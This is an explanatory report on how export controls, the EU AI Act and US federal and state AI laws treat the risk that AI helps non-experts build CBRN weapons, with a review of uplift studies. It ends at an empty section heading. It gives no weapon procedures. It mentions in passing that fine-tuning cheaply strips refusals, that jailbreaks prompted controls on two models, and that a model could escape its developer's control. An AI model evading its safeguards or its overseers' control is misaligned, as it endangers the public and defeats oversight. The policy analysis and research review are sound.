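# Export controls, the EU AI Act and the risk that AI helps non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

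## What do export controls and the EU AI Act regulate, and where does AI fit?

Making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon has so far required specialist training. A capable AI model might make that training matter less, because it can explain a laboratory procedure, suggest why an attempt failed, and answer follow-up questions. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet, and "novices" to mean the untrained people in their experiments. They disagree about how large the uplift is, but several laws and draft laws are already based on the concern that it could be large enough to matter.

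Three bodies of law come up most often in this debate. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports of civilian items with military uses, and the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of arms. The EU AI Act sets conditions for offering AI in Europe and does not regulate exports.

### What an export control is

An export control requires a government licence to send particular goods, software or information to a foreign place or a foreign person, but usually doesn't ban the export. Exporters work out whether they need a licence based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient wants it for. Most commercial goods leave the United States without a licence.

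For much of American history, export controls were a wartime measure. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern system to 1940 and the first comprehensive peacetime statute to 1949, when relations with the Soviet Union were worsening. That same year, the United States and its European allies set up a committee to coordinate restrictions on the Soviet bloc, and in 1952 they added one for China. The targets were governments with armies, laboratories and purchasing agencies. The paper also gives the standing objection that a control may achieve little when a foreign supplier sells the same item, and may hurt American firms.

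### The two American regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR deal mainly with "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military applications. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), but its jurisdiction is much wider than the list. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. BIS has the power to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, but an item can have that status without needing one.

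The ITAR are narrower. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs them under the Arms Export Control Act. They cover the defence articles, defence services and related "technical data" described in the US Munitions List. Technical data is roughly the information needed to design, make or use a defence article. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), a company must register with DDTC before it can apply for a licence, and DDTC may then approve the application, with or without conditions, send it back for correction or deny it. In fiscal 2025 DDTC authorised private sales worth $226.8 billion. A company that cannot tell which regime governs its product can ask DDTC to decide.

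American export law on CBRN weapons extends beyond the EAR and the ITAR. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of certain reactor equipment, and the Department of Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

Both regimes work mainly from lists, but much of what goes into a weapon is ordinary equipment that nobody would think to list. The EAR have therefore included a catch-all control since the early 1990s, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. It requires a licence for any item, listed or not, when the exporter knows that the item will help someone abroad to develop, make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile. For example, a company can export an unlisted pump to a dairy without a licence, but needs one if it knows that the buyer is filling chemical shells.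 BIS can also restrict sales to foreign organisations that it names on its Entity List, and it can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports (an "is-informed" letter).

### Export, reexport, in-country transfer and deemed export

Suppose a company in Ohio makes fermenters, the steel vessels in which microbes grow in bulk. If it ships one to a vaccine maker in Brazil, that is an export. If the vaccine maker sells the vessel on to a firm in Peru, that is a reexport, and the EAR still apply to it. If it instead sells the vessel to another company in Brazil, or keeps it but uses it for something else, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a Brazilian engineer visits the Ohio plant and the company shows her its unpublished production drawings, that is a deemed export to Brazil,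 although nothing has left Ohio. Whether each of these needs a licence depends on the item and the people involved.

Deemed exports matter a good deal for AI. Under the EAR, they cover "technology" (in effect, information) and source code, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Just showing someone the material can count as a release. Boston College's guide to the rules, *Key Definitions*, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical cases. The EAR and the ITAR also count nationality differently. If an engineer was born an Iranian citizen and now holds only Canadian citizenship, the EAR treat a release to her as an export to Canada, while the ITAR treat it as an export to both Canada and Iran.

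Under the EAR, sending unclassified technology or software with strong end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if the sender does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Giving someone the password can require the same authorisation as giving them the contents. Both regimes exclude information that is already public, though under different tests.

### The EU AI Act

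The AI Act resembles the European rules on machinery or medical devices more than arms control. A company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market must meet certain conditions, wherever the company is based. The Act does not require anyone to get permission before sending a model abroad, and it contains no list of forbidden destinations. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to a Californian model sold in Lyon, but would not apply to a French developer's model offered only in Brazil.

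The provisions that bear on weapons concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable general models, whose developers have extra safety duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is an example of a compute threshold. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. (The EU does control exports of dual-use goods, but through a separate regulation.)

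The EU AI Act applies when a developer offers a model on the European market, not when the model crosses a border, so the eventual user's nationality makes no difference. The developer has the same duties whether the model would help an amateur in Lyon or in Lagos. Criminal law, rather than the Act, deals with the person who misuses the model.

### Weights, open release and use through an API

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, which for the largest models takes weeks or months of computation on specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far less computation. Anyone who has the file can run the model without anyone's permission, and can also change it by fine-tuning, a short further round of training that can remove the refusals the developer built in.

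Developers of open-weight models publish the model file for anyone to download. They have no list of who took a copy and no way to recall one. Developers of closed-weight models keep the file on servers they control and let customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. These developers can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, although they may know little about the person behind an account.

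Export law was made for things that move across borders, which closed-weight models do not. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the leading American models stay on servers in the United States while people all over the world use them, so users abroad gain access to a capability without possessing the technology. Whether that access counts as an export is one of the main open questions in this field.

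### Five things that a law could control

A government that wants to keep AI from helping someone build a weapon could control the chips, the model's weights, access to the model, its outputs, or the laboratory goods needed to make the weapon. People who argue about "controlling AI" often have different options in mind.

American export policy has done most on chips. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a developer that cannot buy enough of them will struggle to train a leading model. In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on foreign data centres that rent out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, puts the threshold at more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" for companies with headquarters in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.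 That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that counts for roughly 16,000 units. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity lay outside the EAR, because the supplier ships nothing to the user, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the change. The rule can also reach chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a BIS authorisation if it starts using its chips for the restricted purpose, on the theory that the change of use is itself a transfer.

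These measures do little to reduce the risk from non-experts. Chip controls limit who can train a model, but using a trained model takes only a laptop.

Weights are closer to the problem because they carry the capability itself. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of some models to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the interim final rule of November 2026 rescinds it. The entry applied only to certain closed-weight models. According to Reddie, it left out open-weight models because nobody can contain a file once its developer has published it. That is a fair point about enforcement, but it meant the entry covered models that a developer can already supervise and not those that a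 non-expert could run unsupervised.

Access controls restrict who may use a model, while the model file stays where it is. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it was imposing export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted because officials feared that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, would help with cyber attacks, not because of CBRN weapons. Anthropic responded by restricting access for all users, including Americans. Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Of the four controls on AI, this one fits the non-expert best, because such a person would use a model through an account. It also requires companies to judge their customers' intentions, and Reddie doubts that their commercial incentives suit them to the job.

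A law could also control the model's outputs. The ITAR already cover information, and their definition of technical data, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, includes instructions and plans needed to produce a defence article. It excludes public-domain information and the general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. An engineer can check a blueprint against this definition before sending it, but nobody can classify a model's answer before someone asks the question, because the answer does not exist yet.

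Export controls also cover goods. Someone with advice from a model still needs ingredients and equipment to cause harm, and governments were controlling those long before language models existed. These controls work the same way whether the advice came from a chatbot or a library, which is an advantage if it is uncertain how much AI helps. But an export licence covers only sales abroad, so control over domestic purchases depends on what domestic law requires of the seller.

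### Why the non-expert is a different problem from the state

A state that wants a weapon has scientists, money and time, but it typically lacks some particular material or machine, which it has to buy abroad through a firm that officials can identify and locate. Refusing a licence can then delay it by years. The ITAR's system of checks also relies on officials being able to find the buyer. Under a programme called Blue Lantern, DDTC initiates checks on the foreign parties before it grants a licence. The Congressional Research Service describes how embassy staff also visit sites after delivery, which they could not do if the buyer were an anonymous account.

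Non-experts lack knowledge and skill that a model might supply. They may need only small amounts of fairly ordinary goods. They may sign up for a model under a false name, or download open weights and have no further contact with a company. They may also be Americans in the United States asking an American model how to make a toxin, which is not an export. CSET lists activities that take place wholly inside the United States and involve no foreign person among those that the EAR and the ITAR do not or could not reach.

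International law addressed weapon-making by non-state actors well before AI became a concern. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the main weapons treaties were drafted to stop proliferation among states and, with the possible exception of the Chemical Weapons Convention, are not equipped to deal with anyone else. The UN Security Council tried to fill this gap in 2004 with *Resolution 1540*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which, as Chatham House explains, allowed it to set binding rules. The resolution requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help others do so, and must control "related materials" through measures that include secure storage, border policing and export licensing.

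The resolution lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological ones. It defines a "non-State actor" as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. The definition does not depend on expertise, so it covers both a lone amateur and a terrorist group with a trained chemist.

Resolution 1540's duty to outlaw attempts to build these weapons is easier to apply to AI than its duty to control related materials, because it holds whatever tools a person uses and wherever they live. The UN Security Council defined related materials as materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to develop or make the weapons, and that relevant multilateral treaties or arrangements cover or national control lists include. Whether a state must control a model's weights under the resolution therefore depends largely on whether anyone has listed them, and the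 United States has decided to remove the entry for them from its own control list.

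## Which American laws and bills are written around the non-expert?

The only legal definition to single out non-experts came from a White House executive order of October 2023, more than a year before BIS listed any model weights. The order classed an AI model as risky partly because it could help untrained people towards CBRN weapons, and it lasted less than fifteen months. A bill in Congress widened the wording to "experts or non-experts" but lapsed. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mention CBRN weapons, but their test is how good the model's help is, whoever receives it.

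### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It took the term "dual-use" from export control and applied it to "foundation models", the large general models that companies adapt to many purposes. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives the main elements of the definition. A dual-use foundation model:

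- trains on broad data;
- generally learns by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its own training data without people labelling examples;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health or safety, or would do so after easy modification.

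Most large chatbots would meet every item on this list except the last, so the definition depended in practice on a model's performance at dangerous tasks. The order gave three examples of these tasks, which CNAS (2023), a defence think tank in Washington, reproduced with comments. Two were offensive cyber operations and evading human control. The other was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

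That wording calls for a comparison between what an untrained person can do with the model and what they could do without it, which is close to what researchers call uplift. The order set no numerical threshold for "substantially". Its four verbs cover the stages from planning to attack, and "acquire" would include getting a weapon that somebody else had made. CBRN weapons were only one example, though, and a model that was dangerous solely in cyber operations would also have met the definition.

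A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of CNAS explained that this was because a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove the refusals. This applies most directly to open-weight models.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring companies to report on their work on potential dual-use models, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies did not need permission to train or release models. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

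The lower threshold, 10^23, poorly fits the risk from non-experts. Biological sequence data are the letter codes of DNA, RNA and proteins, and a model trained on them typically produces more sequences. A trained biologist may be able to use a new protein sequence, but most amateurs could not. The threshold makes more sense as a precaution against skilled people designing something new, which is a different concern from the one in the CBRN example.

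President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In 2026 his administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those of the Biden order. But the new order's provisions on advanced models concern cybersecurity and expand voluntary oversight without requiring a licence or clearance before release.

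### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024, while the Biden order was still in force, four members of the House from both parties introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), H.R. 8315. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, to let the government control "covered artificial intelligence systems". The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in its *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) that the bill was needed because BIS had no clear legal authority over transfers of AI systems themselves, so an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

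The sponsors copied much of the order's definition but widened it. A system would count if it substantially lowered the barrier "for experts or non-experts", which makes the user's training irrelevant. It would also count if someone could "foreseeably" modify it to have the dangerous capability, whereas the order had required that the modification be easy. The bill set no minimum number of parameters, and it included systems that had not yet shown a dangerous capability but resembled models in which one had emerged unexpectedly.

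The bill required the Commerce Department to replace this wording with its own definition within 365 days, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It required Commerce to consider "technical and non-technical factors" but did not require it to keep the CBRN test.

The bill would have let the president require any US person, anywhere, to obtain a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered system in-country, or to carry out "other activities" that might support the system's use or operation, including services. Read literally, that might cover running a model on an American server for a customer abroad. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses this kind of remote use for other technology. The committee gave a narrower example. It wanted BIS to be able to demand security checks before American laboratories worked with AI laboratories linked to the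 Chinese military.

That example shows that the bill had little to do with amateurs. Its sponsors treated help to non-experts as one sign that a system was dangerous, but their remedy was to keep the system from foreign adversaries, and an amateur in the United States could have kept using it.

The bill also would not have restricted any export by itself. *The ENFORCE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, notes that the bill would let BIS impose controls without requiring it to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* makes the same point in support of the bill, arguing that it merely settled that BIS's authority reached model weights.

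The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Although it lacked clear authority, BIS used its existing powers to list some model weights that same month. A later export bill, the US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would require licences for certain integrated circuits, so it belongs with the chip controls.

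### Three state laws with a different test

*California SB 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January, is a transparency law for developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It centers on "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things, and the one that concerns weapons is providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon.

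Non-experts were part of the argument for the law, although its definition does not use the word "novices". The California State Senate's published case for the bill quoted a report by the governor's working group on frontier AI, which found growing evidence that models contribute to CBRN risks "for novices".

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and protects unreleased weights from theft. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. Smaller companies that train a frontier model have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

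Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require developers to mitigate the risks they find. The objection is right on the most important point, since the state sets no minimum level of protection. It is slightly overstated, because a developer breaks the law if it fails to provide a safeguard promised in its framework, though it can reduce that legal risk by promising less.

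SB 53's incident rules have a gap for CBRN weapons. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and an attempted CBRN attack fits only the one that consists of harm from a catastrophic risk. If police arrest a man who has spent six months getting a model's help with a pathogen, but before he has hurt anyone, the developer does not appear to have to report this to the state. Another provision requires disclosure within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or injury, but it also applies only to critical safety incidents.

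New York adopted the same definition. Its original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used another term for harm, also connected to CBRN weapons, but an amendment replaced it with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

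The final text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate repeats California's CBRN clause word for word. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's cap is $1 million per violation.

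Illinois used the same clause again in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From then on, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the requirement that California and New York lack. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and on its internal controls, but does not have to test whether the model can help anyone build a weapon.

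### Federal proposals at the end of 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Several federal drafts would go much further than the states have. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,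 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, but would also impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, with a narrower CBRN test than California's. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. On this account, a model that helped an amateur make a nerve agent would not qualify, regardless of how many people it endangered, because the test leaves out chemical weapons. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would override some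 state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of the three state laws.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, which improves the chances of a federal AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

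### What turns on the wording

| Measure | CBRN wording | Who must be helped | Trigger | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Non-experts | Definition of a dual-use model; interim reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Report to the Commerce Department | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
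| ENFORCE Act, as introduced | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for experts or non-experts" | Anyone | Dangerous capability, present or reasonably expected | Obtain an export licence, if the government chose to require one | Lapsed January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon | Anyone | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | In force |
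| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Anyone | Same as California | Similar, with 72-hour reports and a disclosure statement | Effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Anyone | Same as California | Similar, with 72-hour reports and yearly independent audits | Effective 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk from a biological weapon | Anyone | Very large models from the largest developers | Test models and accept outside review; a court may block a model | Private draft |

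If a model gives a trained virologist excellent advice that an amateur could not follow, the state laws' CBRN clause covers it because the advice is expert-level. The ENFORCE Act's wording would also cover it if it lowered the barrier for the virologist, but the non-expert example in the Biden order would not. Another model might give only competent advice, such as a good laboratory technician might offer, but take an amateur through every step of making a crude chemical weapon. That would greatly lower the barrier for the amateur, but whether the help was "expert-level" is arguable, and none of the three state laws defines the term.

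"Expert assistance" can reasonably be read to include an expert teaching a beginner, however simple the words. That reading would bring most of the worrying cases back under the state laws. But a developer that writes its own thresholds is free to choose a narrower reading, under which a model counts only when it matches specialists on hard problems. A model could help amateurs a good deal before it reached that point.

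The state laws also exclude risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is partly sensible, since there is little point in regulating a model for repeating a textbook. But an amateur may have the textbook and still fail. The model may add an explanation of why a particular attempt failed, which no public source contains in a similar form. A developer that applied the exclusion to the underlying facts and ignored the tailored advice could leave out much of the help that matters to a non-expert.

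The harm threshold excludes smaller attacks. A model that could help someone poison 30 people, with no prospect of a larger attack, poses no catastrophic risk as these laws define it, whereas the Biden order had no casualty figure. The size thresholds also exclude some models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. A non-expert who wants to avoid supervision has good reason to choose such a model if it is good enough and its weights are open.

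The state laws count making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a large developer has to publish its risk assessments whether or not it releases the weights openly. In this respect the laws cover more than ECCN 4E091 did.

The two tests also require different evidence. To find out whether a model lowers the barrier for non-experts, researchers have to give untrained people a task, let some of them use the model and compare the results. To find out whether its help is expert-level, specialists can grade its answers, which is quicker and cheaper. A model's answers may get very high grades even if amateurs who use it still fail in the laboratory.

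## How much does AI help non-experts towards these weapons?

Most of the evidence is about biology, with much less on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biology evidence is mixed. Untrained people do far better on written biology problems with a model's help, but in the one large trial that put novices in a laboratory, the group with models finished the work no more often than the group with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

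### Written tests of models and people

Early results were reassuring. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a red-team study in which people played attackers planning a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (recounted in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

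Models have since overtaken specialists on many written tests. One of the most widely used is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio released in 2025. Its 322 questions cover troubleshooting virology experiments, which is closer to practical skill than textbook recall. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

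The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that models exceed the expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

None of these figures measures uplift, because no untrained person took part. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer computing task, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Across eight sets of problems, novices with models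 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That is a large effect, even allowing for the small number of participants. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which weakens the comparison. Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 28%, above the experts' average but far below what the latest models score by themselves.

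AISI has come closer to testing practical use. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with a model as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This second finding is evidence that models help only if similar novices fail without one, and in the largest trial so far some succeeded without one.

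### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology.

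All participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The internet group could search, read forums and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools on the group's devices and on the network.

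The participants worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

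The models seemed somewhat more helpful on less demanding measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after basic pipetting, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

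Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that they had not planned before seeing the data. They pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could modestly hinder novices, have no effect or more than double their chance of success. The analysis put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

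### What the null result means

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the core tasks. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but only nine people did in total. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

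The result is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that a chatbot can turn almost anyone into a competent virologist within weeks. These 77 participants had an equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and models without the usual filters, but 73 of them did not complete the core tasks. The pooled analysis also suggests that, for models of that generation, the average effect per task is unlikely to exceed a factor of about 2.6.

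These results are harder to apply to a real attacker. The trial left out some of the hardest parts, such as buying materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks into one continuous project and avoiding the police. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks and could also study at home, which the trial's rules forbade. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

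More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to culture cells without a model, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Low measured uplift can mean that a model adds little, but for some tasks it may partly mean that novices were already more capable than people assumed.

Even a much larger effect in the laboratory might not raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only an opinion, but it is plausible because an attacker also needs a motive, money and a way to avoid being caught.

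### Why written and laboratory results diverge

One explanation is that test questions are much better than the questions novices ask. Experts write the tests, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant, and may not notice when a model's answer is wrong. This would explain why models alone often beat the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Novices in the laboratory trial may also have left out useful information, since 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

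Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a task rather than reading about it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that the hard part is carrying them out. On this view, biologists learn much as plumbers and surgeons do, by watching someone skilled and failing repeatedly under supervision. The trial offers some support, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show a technique.

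Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The internet group's success at cell culture supports their argument for that skill, but the low completion rates for the harder tasks suggest that inexperience is still a barrier to more complex work.

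A third possibility is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task, looking at a decision that participants could make on a computer before any hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

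That is a success rate of 41% for people who started the hands-on stage with a workable plan, compared with 16% for the whole model group. The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle.

If bad advice was the main problem, newer and better models should help novices much more than older ones did, but the gain will be smaller if the main problem was manual skill.

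### What is known about 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle poorly written prompts better. They therefore think future trials could find greater uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but they reanalysed an old trial rather than testing new novices in a laboratory.

Other recent work tests models rather than people. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions thought to matter most for real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw data from routine experiments. This is close to the help a struggling novice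 needs, but OpenAI measured how well models do the tasks, not how much they help a beginner.

Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices can do anything dangerous with such a system.

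### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

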